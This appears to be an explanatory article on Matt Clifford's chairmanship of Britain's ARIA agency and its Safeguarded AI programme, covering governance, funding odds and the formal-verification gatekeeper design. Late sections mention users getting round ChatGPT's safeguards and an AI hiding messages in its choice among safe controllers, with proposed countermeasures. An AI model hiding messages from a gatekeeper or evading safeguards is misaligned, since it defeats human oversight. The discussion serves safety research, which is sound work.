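# Matt Clifford as chair of ARIA and its Safeguarded AI programme

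## ARIA's founding in 2022–23 and the job of its chair

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that pays for scientific research with a high chance of failing. Taxpayers fund it, but ministers do not choose its projects. Matt Clifford, a start-up investor, chaired its board from August 2022 until autumn 2026. He resigned after joining the AI company Anthropic.

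ARIA's programmes range from neurotechnology to synthetic plants. Safeguarded AI is the £59 million programme that David "davidad" Dalrymple designed to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. It draws on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement. For example, a railway engineer might prove that no sequence of inputs can turn the signals green for two trains on crossing tracks.

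Clifford chaired the agency that paid for that programme, but the way ministers and Parliament set ARIA up meant that he did not pick it.

### Why Britain wanted its own DARPA

Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief aide when Johnson was prime minister, was ARIA's architect, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria's CEO and chair to be tech start-up investors* (2022). He wanted a body that would fund risky early-stage science the way DARPA, the US defence research agency, had supported work leading to the internet, driverless cars and drones. The United States created DARPA, originally called ARPA, in 1958 because it feared falling behind the Soviet Union after Sputnik, according to Frontier Economics' *R&D Moonshot*.

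Johnson's government floated the idea of the agency in December 2019 and put a figure of £800 million on it in July 2020. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) lists the features officials meant to copy. Research would be organised into long programmes with ambitious goals, each led by one person with a good deal of freedom over how to spend its money. The agency would expect to miss most of its goals but still gain something from the failures, such as a partial solution useful elsewhere.

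The DARPA model is unusual in the role it gives the person in charge. A scientist or engineer takes a temporary job at the agency, forms a view about what might be possible in a neglected area, and assembles a set of teams to find out. DARPA calls this person a programme manager, while ARIA uses the title programme director and hires for three to five years. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, contrasted the model with two familiar ways for a government to fund research, which are to name a problem and look for work that solves it, or to give good scientists money and leave them alone.

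If a DARPA project yields something useful, the Pentagon has an enormous procurement budget and may well buy it. ARIA has no defence mission and no comparable customer. Baroness Neville-Jones raised this in November 2024, when Clifford and Gur gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, published as *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2024). She asked how anything like GPS would come out of British research without such a buyer. Gur's answer was entrepreneurship. He had been one of the first programme directors at ARPA-E, a US energy agency modelled on DARPA, which also could not count on government as a customer and had relied on start-ups instead. As evidence that this could work in Britain, he pointed to foreign venture capital firms that were opening UK teams through ARIA. That is a decent sign of investor interest, but it doesn't show whether anyone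 will buy what ARIA's researchers invent, which was Neville-Jones's concern.

ARIA is also much smaller than DARPA. In *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, put DARPA's budget at $4 billion a year and ARIA's at £1 billion over five years. At the exchange rates of the time, DARPA's annual budget was roughly fifteen times as large.

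### What the law allows

Parliament passed the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* in February 2022, and ARIA was legally established on 25 January 2023. The Act's best-known provision, section 3 on "tolerance to failure", allows ARIA, when deciding what to do, to "give particular weight" to the large benefits that could come from research with a high risk of failure.

Clifford has called section 3 of the ARIA Act a mandate to take risks, though its wording only permits ARIA to take them. That permission matters because ARIA's chief executive is also its accounting officer, who must answer to Parliament for the propriety and value for money of everything the agency spends. An accounting officer would ordinarily struggle to defend a portfolio in which most programmes miss their targets, but ARIA's can cite section 3.

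Other sections of the Act partly protect ARIA from ministers. The government cannot dissolve the agency until ten years after the Act passed, so not before February 2032, and even then both Houses must approve. The secretary of state can give ARIA orders only on grounds of national security, and ARIA must obey those. But the Act does not guarantee funding. Ministers "may" make grants, with conditions if they like, so an unfriendly government could withhold ARIA's funding without dissolving it.

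The initial £800 million was to last until 2025–26, but spending started slowly. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) shows that ARIA spent £30.7 million in 2024–25 and £152.3 million the year after, by which point it had research agreements worth £514 million in force. The underspending is partly deliberate. ARIA does not try to use up its annual limit, because programme directors are supposed to be free to cut a project and move the money at short notice.

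Two exemptions set ARIA apart from other public funders. The first is from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask a public authority for its documents. MPs objected to this exemption while the bill was going through the Commons, according to a House of Lords briefing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) became ARIA's sponsor in 2023, and its *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) requires ARIA to publish who receives its programme money, except where national security is at stake. ARIA must also publish the regional spread of that money and its own larger running costs, and answer requests for environmental information. The National Audit Office can examine its value for money.

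Gur told MPs in 2025 that the exemption was "not a mandate to operate in secret", and ARIA publishes a lot, including early drafts of programmes. But no outsider can compel it to release an internal approval paper or the minutes of an internal debate. How much the public learns about why a programme was started or changed depends mostly on what ARIA, or somebody involved, chooses to disclose.

The second exemption is from paperwork, and it may matter more than the first. A British public body normally has to write a business case for each sizeable piece of spending and get it approved by its department and sometimes the Treasury. Lord Willetts, a former science minister, examined this process for research in his *Independent review of the DSIT business case and approvals process* (2024). UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, put the average time to develop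 an investment proposal and get a decision at 17 months. One sample of the department's business cases averaged 249 pages with annexes. In one case, officials planning screen-technology facilities deleted every mention of specific technologies because these would have been obsolete before approval came.

ARIA needed only one business case for all its spending under its first funding settlement. Public bodies must ask permission for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive". That phrase could cover nearly all of ARIA's work, so DSIT wrote into its agreement with ARIA that investing in novel or contentious research does not count. ARIA is also exempt from the usual public procurement rules and can pay up to 24 senior people above the normal Treasury thresholds. Willetts wanted the ARIA model to succeed but worried that people might conclude ARIA was the only place for high-risk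 public research, and leave the usual bureaucracy in place everywhere else.

### Clifford's appointment

The government's first choice of chief executive was Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, who pulled out in March 2022 for personal reasons. Research Professional News' *Ilan Gur appointed CEO of £800 million R&D funding agency* reports that his withdrawal was described at the time as a "serious blow". On 19 July the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, appointed Ilan Gur as chief executive and Clifford as chair. Both started on 15 August, Gur for an initial two years and Clifford for four, as Kwarteng told Parliament in *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Debate*.

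Gur was a materials scientist who had founded two companies and then Activate, a US non-profit that helps scientists bring research to market. Clifford had worked at the consultancy McKinsey and then co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in technically talented people and, by the government's account, had helped build companies worth over $10 billion. According to the official announcement, *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, he had also co-founded Code First Girls and sat on the council of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency.

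Times Higher Education suggested that appointing two people from the world of investors and start-ups might raise questions about the agency's direction, since Cummings had conceived it as a funder of blue-sky research and had said he would prefer researchers to run it. Cummings nevertheless welcomed the appointments. The concern has some merit in Clifford's case, since he openly thinks about research funding as a venture capitalist would, but it applies less to what ARIA funds, because the chair doesn't choose that.

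Clifford also worked unpaid and part-time as the prime minister's representative for the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He later led the AI Opportunities Action Plan and served as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities.

In 2024 Lord Borwick asked Clifford whether advising the secretary of state muddied his independence as chair of an agency that was meant to be independent of that minister. Clifford replied that the advisory work had been an asset because it gave him relationships he could use to make ARIA's case at the next spending review. He was probably right, but he also rather conceded Borwick's point, since a chair who relies on closeness to ministers for the agency's money has something to lose by annoying them. Clifford also said that the department had respected ARIA's freedoms in practice, both before and after the 2024 change of government. Ministers reappointed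 him in September 2025, for a term due to run until August 2030.

### Who decides what

Under the framework agreement, ARIA, rather than ministers, sets the portfolio of programmes, and people with relevant technical expertise decide which projects get money. ARIA's board delegates authority to the chief executive, who delegates it to the programme directors.

The board has at most twelve members, most of them from outside the agency's staff, and the government's chief scientific adviser has a seat by law. It met four times in 2025–26. Each year it approves ARIA's risk appetite, a statement of how much risk the agency will accept and of what kind. ARIA accepts a high level of scientific risk but little risk of fraud, lawbreaking, or safety and security failures. A programme may therefore fail completely without anyone having done anything wrong, but a careless contract would still count as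 a mistake.

The board does not decide on individual programmes. The Act lets ARIA decide how far, and on what terms, to delegate its functions. Clifford told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that one very important early decision was that the board "would not directly intervene" in individual programmes. It would oversee the executives closely and let them oversee the programmes. An ethics committee of the board reviews controversial work, but Gur told MPs that ARIA had deliberately not let it make the decisions, because a committee would tend to choose whatever nobody objected to.

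The chair leads the board, represents it to the secretary of state, and must make sure ARIA has a robust policy on conflicts of interest. The chair's strongest power is appointing the chief executive. Ministers picked the first one, but the chair appoints every later one after consulting the other outside members, and the secretary of state can refuse consent only for reasons of national security. Clifford used this power once, to appoint Kathleen Fisher, who had run an office at DARPA, after a search that drew 330 applicants. She replaced Gur in February 2026. If Clifford shaped ARIA's research at all, he most likely did so through this appointment.

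ARIA's executive approves each programme and its budget. The chief executive can also sign off individual proposals, as Gur did for a programme on cooling the climate. Programme directors design the programmes, choose the projects, and decide which to drop.

### One programme, from idea to grant

The Scaling Compute programme began with Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer with experience in research and at a start-up, who joined ARIA as one of its first programme directors. Before he could design a programme, he had to define an "opportunity space", ARIA's term for an area that is important, underexplored and ripe for a breakthrough. His opportunity space was the idea that computers could become far more efficient by borrowing principles from nature.

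After feedback from researchers, Bramhavar wrote the first programme thesis that ARIA released, a public document stating the programme's aim, reasoning and plan. The aim was to cut the cost of AI hardware to a thousandth of what it was. He got that number by talking to AI companies and the big data-centre operators. A thousandfold gain would be enough to make them reconsider their supply chains, and it was so far beyond their own plans that they were unlikely to achieve it on their own.

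Next came internal approval. Gur described four tests to the Lords:

- Would success have a reasonable chance of being transformative?
- Is the programme different from what others already fund?
- Is it clear enough for researchers to know what they are applying for?
- Has the programme director designed it responsibly, with regulation and ethics in mind?

After getting approval, Bramhavar invited applications and picked a set of projects, some of which competed with one another. ARIA published the list of grantees in autumn 2024. The list included several British start-ups and at least one foreign organisation that was setting up a UK subsidiary to do the work. ARIA pays the full cost of the research and lets grantees keep their intellectual property, but it asks for an extra royalty if they license that property to a company outside the UK.

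After the grants go out, ARIA's programme directors visit their teams every quarter and rate each project red, amber or green. Gur told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that within six months Bramhavar had concluded that two of his projects were not what he had thought, and ARIA moved to shut them down.

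## Clifford's case for high-risk research, and his view of ARIA's part in AI

As chair of ARIA, Clifford had to defend a public agency while expecting nearly all of its programmes to miss their goals. He did this most fully before two parliamentary committees: the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 12 November 2024 and the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 September 2025. Gur appeared with him both times and answered most of the questions about programmes.

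### Why he expected most programmes to fail

In a 2024 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Clifford argued that the incentives in academic science leave too little very risky research being done. Researchers need publications and citations to advance, he said, so a scientist who spends years on a long shot and finds nothing will fall behind colleagues who take small, safe steps. He thought ARIA could fund some of this research, provided that few people could veto a proposal, since a long chain of approvals tends to weed out strange ideas along with bad ones.

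Clifford saw ARIA as one experiment in funding science when people had tried very few, and he did not claim that the existing system was broken. He estimated that ARIA accounts for about 1% of Britain's public research spending. This makes his case much easier to accept, because if every ARIA programme failed, the country would have wasted only that 1%.

As chair, Clifford thought his main job was to keep ARIA willing to take risks. In his first chair's letter, in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024), he warned that the agency would always be tempted to seek quick wins or safe bets to have something to show. He called that the opposite of good stewardship. He also warned the Lords about the temptation to disguise failures to make the success rate look better. He told them he would be "comfortable if all but one of these early programmes" failed, and that more than one success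 would surprise him.

To make that tolerable, each programme has to aim very high. Clifford's rule was that ARIA should fund a programme only if its success would justify the agency's existence even if everything else failed. His example was DARPA, which would arguably have been worth its cost for the internet alone. He took this idea from venture capital, where most investments lose money and a few winners pay for the rest. Venture capitalists can measure their returns in money, but ARIA takes no shares in what it funds, so someone has to judge whether the benefits to health, living standards and the economy were large enough.

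Clifford's rule covers only how valuable a project would be if it worked, so even a proposal for a perpetual-motion machine would pass. Gur offered the Lords a rough check on plausibility. If every expert thinks a programme is brilliant, it will probably happen without ARIA, and if they all think it is hopeless, it probably is. If half think it is brilliant and half think it is a waste of money, it may be worth a try. This seems sensible, but it doesn't distinguish an idea with a 20% chance of working from one with a 0.2% chance, since experts could split evenly over either.

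### The odds of a single success

Lord Wei asked how ARIA would weigh a project with a 5% chance of an amazing breakthrough against a safer, duller one. Gur replied that any such estimate would be very uncertain. Neither he nor Clifford gave the committees a probability for any programme.

If seven independent programmes each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.95 to the power of seven, or about 70%, which leaves about a 30% chance of at least one success. The table shows the same calculation for other cases. ARIA had seven programmes when Clifford spoke to the Lords and 15 by March 2026, and Gur told MPs it might need as many as 20 research areas in its first decade.

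| Chance of success for each programme | At least one success from 7 | From 15 | From 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| 5% | 30% | 54% | 64% |
| 10% | 52% | 79% | 88% |

Clifford took one success for granted when he spoke of "all but one" failing. If each programme has a 5% or even 10% chance of success, the most likely result from the first seven is no successes at all. For a 90% chance of at least one success, each programme would need a 28% chance, and two or more successes would then be more likely than not. So if Clifford was right that a second success would be surprising, he should have been prepared for none. Gur came closer to admitting this when he told the Lords that ARIA needed a big enough portfolio, and enough time, to get lucky.

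The calculation is also right only if the programmes succeed or fail independently, which they probably don't. They share an agency, a way of choosing ideas and a pool of British investors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that investors will pay to scale up ARIA's inventions, and that each programme has a 10% chance of success if they do and none if they don't. Each programme still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success from 20 drops from 64% to 44%, and adding more programmes could never raise it above 50%.

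The probabilities are also guesses. If the true figure is 1% rather than 5%, ARIA is a much worse bet, but it would take a long time to find out. Seven failures in a row would happen 70% of the time at 5% and 93% of the time at 1%, so they would barely help distinguish the two. Clifford was right that people should not write ARIA off after a few failed programmes. But the same reasoning would also excuse a badly run agency, and he did not tell either committee how many failures should change their minds.

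The case still holds because a success might be worth so much. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025), the agency had approved £471 million for its first seven programmes, or about £67 million each. A programme with a 5% chance of success breaks even on average if success would be worth about £1.3 billion to Britain. With a 1% chance, success would have to be worth £6.7 billion. Both amounts are small next to the value of the internet or mRNA vaccines, so ARIA could badly overestimate its odds and still be a good use of money, as long as Britain gets the benefit.

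### Who gets the benefit

Lord Drayson, a former science minister, doubted that the growth from ARIA's research would happen in Britain. ARIA was funding work at Cornell University in the United States, and Cornell would keep the intellectual property. Even British start-ups would need large sums to grow, and much of that money might come from abroad. He asked how ARIA would make sure that the growth happened in Britain.

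Clifford answered that ARIA exists for value creation (the total benefit an invention brings), not value capture (the part its inventor or funder keeps). He said that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and that most of the rest goes to consumers. If an ARIA programme transformed the treatment of brain disorders, it would be nice for a British company to make a fortune from it, but the main gain would be that British patients got better.

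He did not give a source for the 2%, but it almost certainly comes from a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation since the Second World War. They keep roughly 7% at first, and that share shrinks as competitors catch up.

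Clifford quoted the figure fairly, and it is a decent reason for ARIA not to worry about owning shares, but it doesn't answer Drayson's concern. The consumers who receive the other 98% live all over the world, and Britain makes up only about 3% of the world economy. British patients could benefit from a brain treatment even if American taxpayers had paid for it. Clifford's argument shows why Britain should adopt new technology quickly. To show that Britain should pay to invent it, he also needs to claim that the invention would otherwise come much later or not at all. ARIA tries to choose programmes for which that is true, but nobody can check it in advance. Drayson said he was "not convinced", and Baroness Brown, who chaired the session, closed it by raising the same concern.

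On AI, at least, Clifford later moved towards Drayson's view. In *Going for Growth* (2026), an episode of the BBC podcast *Radical*, he still held that most of the gains from a technology go to those who adopt it. But he also argued for value capture, saying that Britain needed some successful AI companies of its own. Without them, the profits and tax receipts might build up abroad while British workers lived through the disruption.

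### What happened at ARPA-E

People cite DARPA's famous projects because they succeeded, which makes those projects weak evidence for the model. Gur's former agency, ARPA-E, is a better guide to ARIA's prospects because, like ARIA, it had no government customer.

ARPA-E projects were five times as likely as those in the US energy department's other research programmes to lead to both a patent and a scientific publication, according to a 2018 report by ITIF, a Washington think tank.

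ARPA-E's record in business is less impressive. The main study is *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020). It compared 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E money in 2010 with 1,262 other clean-technology start-ups of the same age, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. The ARPA-E companies patented at twice the rate of similar firms, UMass Amherst reported. The study also examined whether each company had survived to 2019, been acquired, gone public or raised venture capital. On these measures the ARPA-E companies did better than the applicants ARPA-E had rejected, but not significantly better than other clean-technology start-ups. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that ARPA-E had not fully solved the "valley of death", the stretch between a working invention and a viable business where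 many companies run out of money.

Twenty-five companies are too few to settle much. If ARPA-E's strategy depended on one company in 20 becoming enormous, the sample would contain only about one such company. Still, the result looks a lot like what the Lords feared for Britain, with more inventions but no clear gain in successful businesses.

ARIA hopes to do better by working on the business side from the start. It has committed £61 million to nine "Activation Partners", outside organisations that help researchers found companies or get inventions into use. ARIA reported in July 2026 that a scheme run by one of them, the investment firm Fifty Years, had led to 26 new companies by that spring. The companies had raised just over £7.5 million in total, an average of roughly £290,000 each. That is enough to get started, but they are years away from the stage at which ARPA-E's companies struggled.

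### Other objections

ARIA's programmes run for three to five years. Allison Gardner, an MP on the Commons committee, said that getting the equipment working for a difficult experiment could take three years, after which the researchers would have to look for new money. Gur said that a good programme could lead to a second and a third. Clifford was more worried about researchers becoming dependent on one funder. As a venture capitalist, he had learned that something was usually wrong if he was still a company's next funder after three to five years. He would count a programme as a failure if nobody else wanted to take it over by then.

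Gardner replied that this sounded like the short-term funding researchers already suffered from. She had a point. ARIA chooses areas because other funders neglect them, so it is a lot to expect those funders to step in within five years. ARIA has also put more of its own money into areas it likes. In February 2026 it announced £50 million for a laboratory building on Bramhavar's computing programme, and it has started a second programme on brain technology. Both may be good decisions, but they push ARIA towards the role Clifford wanted it to avoid.

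Chi Onwurah pointed out that DARPA has to comply with America's freedom of information law. Clifford answered that ARIA's exemption was different from secrecy, and that he preferred ARIA as it was to an agency that came under the law but published less. But nobody had proposed that ARIA publish less, and it could answer requests while publishing as it does now. His better argument was about the burden on a small organisation, which had 53 staff in March 2025. ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2025) shows that it took four weeks to deal with one of the environmental requests it must still answer, by sending its annual report. That request was easy to answer, so it is weak evidence of how heavy the burden would be.

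ARIA voluntarily put the proposals and contracts for its research on cooling the climate online when the work drew public hostility. It also gave an outside committee the right to voice concerns publicly at any time, though not to stop the work. But such openness depends on ARIA anticipating what people will want to ask. Kit Malthouse, another MP, asked what would stop a programme director from leaving to join an organisation they had just funded. Gur said that ARIA had conflict-of-interest rules for current staff but was still writing its policy for those who leave.

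Steve Race, the MP for Exeter, asked why more than half of ARIA's money went to London and the south-east. Gur replied that programme directors judged how well a proposal fitted their plans, regardless of the institution's reputation, and that one set of awards in plant science had included nobody from the south-east. Two new directors were about to tour the regions looking for applicants.

The combined share of awards going to London, the South East and the East of England rose slightly the following year, from 66.1% in 2024–25 to 67.6% in 2025–26. London and the South East's share fell from 51.2% to 40.0%, but the share going to the East of England, which includes Cambridge, rose from 14.9% to 27.6%. An agency looking for rare breakthroughs could reasonably ignore geography, but ARIA sets itself a geographical target for the people it consults when designing programmes, and only three of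 its eight new programmes met it.

Onwurah also raised a report that ARIA had spent just £16.5 million on research in two years. The figure covered only 2024–25, but the description was fair because ARIA's first funded projects began in May 2024. Gur said the pace was "exactly as expected", because ARIA had committed roughly £400 million that it would pay out over several years. This was a little generous, since ARIA had aimed to have six programmes under way by December 2024 and had three by the following March. Clifford blamed long notice periods. ARIA could not legally be established until it had a finance chief, and the one it wanted could not leave her old job quickly. The problem has since mostly gone away, as research spending reached £128.5 million in 2025–26.

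### What Clifford said about ARIA and AI

When MPs asked Clifford what Britain could offer in AI, he first mentioned its concentration of talent, which he attributed to the universities and Google DeepMind. He thought the best opportunities lay in combining AI with other fields in which Britain is strong, such as the life sciences or finance, and he hoped ARIA could contribute to the scientific side.

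In October 2025, ARIA invited proposals for "AI Scientist" projects, in line with what Clifford had told the committee a month earlier. It went on to fund 12 projects, each lasting nine months, to test whether AI systems can form a hypothesis, run the experiment in an automated laboratory and decide what to try next.

He was more guarded about safety. Emily Darlington, the MP for Milton Keynes Central, asked whether Britain should try to have the safest AI rather than the best models. Clifford left the question of regulation to the government and pointed to the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, which then had more than 80 machine-learning researchers. He said such technical expertise gives policymakers options, and linked this to what Gur had said about ARIA's role.

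Gardner asked about AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and do what their makers claim. Clifford agreed that Britain could do well at it, because companies will only adopt AI they feel they can trust. That argument gives safety research a commercial purpose, and it is probably right for a power grid or a medicines factory, but it is less convincing for everyday uses. Clifford himself told the BBC that ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users, who evidently did not wait for assurance before using it.

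Safeguarded AI is ARIA's most direct attempt at assurance, but it was Gur who brought it up. He told MPs that few people worked across both AI and the mathematics that can prove how a system will behave, and that Dalrymple had looked early on for industries that would want such proofs. One result was a project between the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca on using AI to control medicine manufacturing.

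Clifford also discussed state capacity, a government's practical ability to get things done, with ChinaTalk. He said that even a country that only wanted to regulate AI would need more expertise than most governments had. He thought ARIA and the AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) had attracted talented people because the government had cleared away the usual bureaucracy. By 2026 he was describing ARIA itself as state capacity. He told the BBC that public funding for new technology affects who ends up with power over it, and that he did not want a handful of private American companies to decide everything about AI. He thought ARIA's work on energy-efficient chips could help if companies designed and built some of those chips in Britain. About five months later he joined Anthropic, a private American AI company.

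Clifford has made no known public statement that mentions Safeguarded AI by name. He came closest in his chair's letter of July 2026, writing that ARIA had made "bold revisions" in areas such as AI to keep up with the technology, while staying true to its programmes' original intent. He may have had Safeguarded AI in mind, since the same ARIA report lists it among the programmes that changed direction that year. Dalrymple had publicly explained that change eight months earlier, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

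## Safeguarded AI as first designed, 2023–2025

Dalrymple's original plan began with a worry about testing, which only covers situations somebody has thought of. In his opportunity space, *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), he argued that powerful AI systems might find and exploit situations that no human had experienced or understood. He noted that even AI systems far better than any human at the board game Go have surprising weaknesses.

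His programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), applied this to the two main ways of checking an AI model before release. In an evaluation, testers ask the model a fixed list of questions and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled users try to make it misbehave. Either method can show the developer that a model is unsafe, but finding no problems shows much less, because the public will try things the testers didn't and will build the model into larger programs that nobody has tested.

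*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the ideas behind the programme. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of evaluation but whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release. Four of the paper's 17 authors said it came about largely because the Bletchley summit, on which Clifford had worked, showed them how similar their plans were.

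All this is a good reason not to treat a test that finds no problems as a guarantee, but it is much harder to show that anything else can provide one.

### A guarantee for an electricity grid

Dalrymple's alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world behaves and responds to what the AI does. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the AI will keep to the specification in the world that the model describes. If M is the world model, φ the specification and π the AI's policy (its rule for choosing what to do in each situation), the guarantee has this form:

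P(π violates φ in M) ≤ ε

Here ε is the level of risk that people have decided to accept.

One use Dalrymple proposed was balancing an electricity grid, where supply has to match demand from second to second. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of this in Britain at £7 billion in 2022–23, so even a slightly better controller could save a lot of money. Suppose an AI will run the batteries and gas plants on a regional grid. The figures for this grid are illustrative.

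The world model would contain the grid's lines, power stations and batteries, and the physics connecting them. When demand exceeds supply, for example, the frequency of the current drops below its normal 50 hertz. Some parts of the model would be probabilities, such as a 1-in-5,000 chance that a particular power station fails in any hour. Where no reliable probability is known, the model can set limits instead. One limit might be that wind power falls by no more than 200 megawatts in five minutes, and the guarantee would then have to hold for every fall up to that size. AI assistants would help to write the model, and human experts would audit it.

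The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, or each line to carry no more than its rated load. If the operator accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a violation in any hour, the chance of at least one violation over the 8,760 hours in a year is at most about 0.9%.

A general-purpose AI would then train a controller and write a proof that it meets the specification. One type of proof Dalrymple listed, a barrier certificate, gives every possible state of the grid a danger score. The score is never negative and is at least 1 in any state the specification forbids. The proof shows that under this controller the score never rises on average from one moment to the next, whatever the wind does within the model's limits. If the grid starts the hour with a score of one in a million, its chance of reaching a forbidden state during that hour is at most one in a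 million, because any higher chance would mean the average score had risen.

Finding such a scoring rule may be extremely hard, but checking the proof is easy by comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. Nobody therefore has to understand or trust the AI that wrote the proof. If the proof fails, the gatekeeper blocks the controller, and the AI can learn from whatever case made the proof fail, such as a still evening when the batteries are almost empty.

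An AI could still hide a message in its choice among several safe controllers. Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple as the programme's technical specialist, addressed this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She suggested that the gatekeeper could also require proof that no other solution meets the requirements, so the AI could only give that solution or refuse. Her looser version limits how much information the choice can carry. This seems more realistic for a grid, which has many acceptable controllers.

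Once the controller is running, a monitor compares the grid's readings with the model. If wind power drops by 300 megawatts in five minutes, the model was wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. The monitor then hands over to a backup controller, which might keep a lot of gas power in reserve. That would cost more but be safe in a wider range of conditions. In one version of this design, the clever controller may act only while the grid is in a state from which the backup could still rescue it, so the proof has to cover only the next couple of steps.

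Some guarantees in the plan were weaker than this. Dalrymple and colleagues ranked verifiers from 0 to 10, with a proved upper limit on risk at level 9, and wrote that strong guarantees need at least level 8. The revised programme thesis set a target of levels 7 to 9. At level 7, the verifier searches for the worst cases and produces an estimate that would become correct if the search ran forever. Nobody can say how far off the estimate is at any given point, so a grid operator would have no ε to rely on.

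### What ARIA paid for

ARIA divided the £59 million programme into three technical areas and planned to spend it over four years.

| Area | What it was meant to produce | Main funding announced |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tooling | Languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs | £3.5 million for the first call, on theory |
| Machine learning | AI that helps build the models and trains controllers that come with proofs | £18 million for a single non-profit body |
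| Applications | Trials in safety-critical industries | £5.4 million, then £8.4 million |

These sums come to £35.3 million. Separate calls covered software, user interfaces and social science.

The tooling work started with 22 theory projects, led mostly by university mathematicians and computer scientists. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, they were to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages that everyone else would use. Somebody also had to choose φ and ε, and the social scientists worked on that problem. ARIA funded projects on AI that follows the law and on how to combine different people's preferences about safety.

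Dalrymple wanted the tooling to be open source but the machine-learning work to be secret. A method for making AI provably obey any specification would also work for a harmful one, so he expected success in this area to make misuse easier. ARIA therefore wanted one organisation with strong security and governance to do all the machine-learning work. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals. It cancelled the area before any winner could begin the main work, so nobody has built the original design as a whole.

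In August 2024 Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, became the programme's scientific director. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) linked the appointment to his research on a "Cautious Scientist AI", which would learn many theories that might explain the data, weight them by plausibility, and reason across all of them. On the grid, for example, it might weigh several explanations for why a wind farm keeps cutting out. Bengio supported the programme, which Dalrymple still led. But the revised thesis accepted weaker guarantees to allow methods like Bengio's, which approximate the right probabilities and get better with more computing power.

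ARIA planned to select about ten teams for the applications area. One of them, at the University of Oxford (2025), is working on the grid problem. It aims to give operators enough confidence to let many AI agents coordinate flexible electricity supply and demand.

The AstraZeneca project that Gur described to MPs began in January 2025. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists its end date as 30 November 2027. The project has no known published results.

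The SAILS project, led by the start-up HASH, has produced more. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. This is useful groundwork, which is what the first phase of the applications area was meant to deliver, but neither project is known to have put a gatekeeper in charge of a system.

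### A deal between rivals

Dalrymple also hoped to change what AI developers and governments would agree to. They could promise to use their most dangerous systems only through gatekeepers. The public would get the proven grid controller, but no direct access to the AI that designed it. Rivals could check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as inspections made nuclear treaties possible. In the meantime, gatekept AI could strengthen power grids and other infrastructure against rogue AI.

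The thesis includes a simple game-theory model of this deal, in which two players each choose between safe AI and ordinary AI. Dalrymple estimated that people in 2024 expected safe AI to take 30 years of research and to deliver only 3% of the economic value of ordinary AI in the meantime. On those terms, neither player wants a deal. He thought a successful programme could cut the wait to ten years and raise the value to about 17%. With future gains discounted at 5.33% a year, each player would then keep about 66% of the long-run total, despite giving up 83% of the value for ten years.

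The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to race if it expects the other to race. So even in the good case, a deal is possible in the model but not necessarily likely.

The result also depends on how dangerous the players think ordinary AI is. Dalrymple set the chance of catastrophe at 50% because he considered it the least confident assumption available. His sensitivity analysis shows that if the risk is low enough, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. So a working gatekeeper wouldn't be enough unless governments and companies also saw AI without one as very dangerous.

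Checking compliance is also harder than checking a proof. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson asked how anyone would know that the machine in front of them was the one described in the proof. Ammann's answer was cryptographic authentication combined with tamper-resistant hardware. That might work for a particular machine, but it wouldn't show that its owner wasn't running another, uncertified AI elsewhere.

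### Can the world model be good enough?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that with a world model you haven't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

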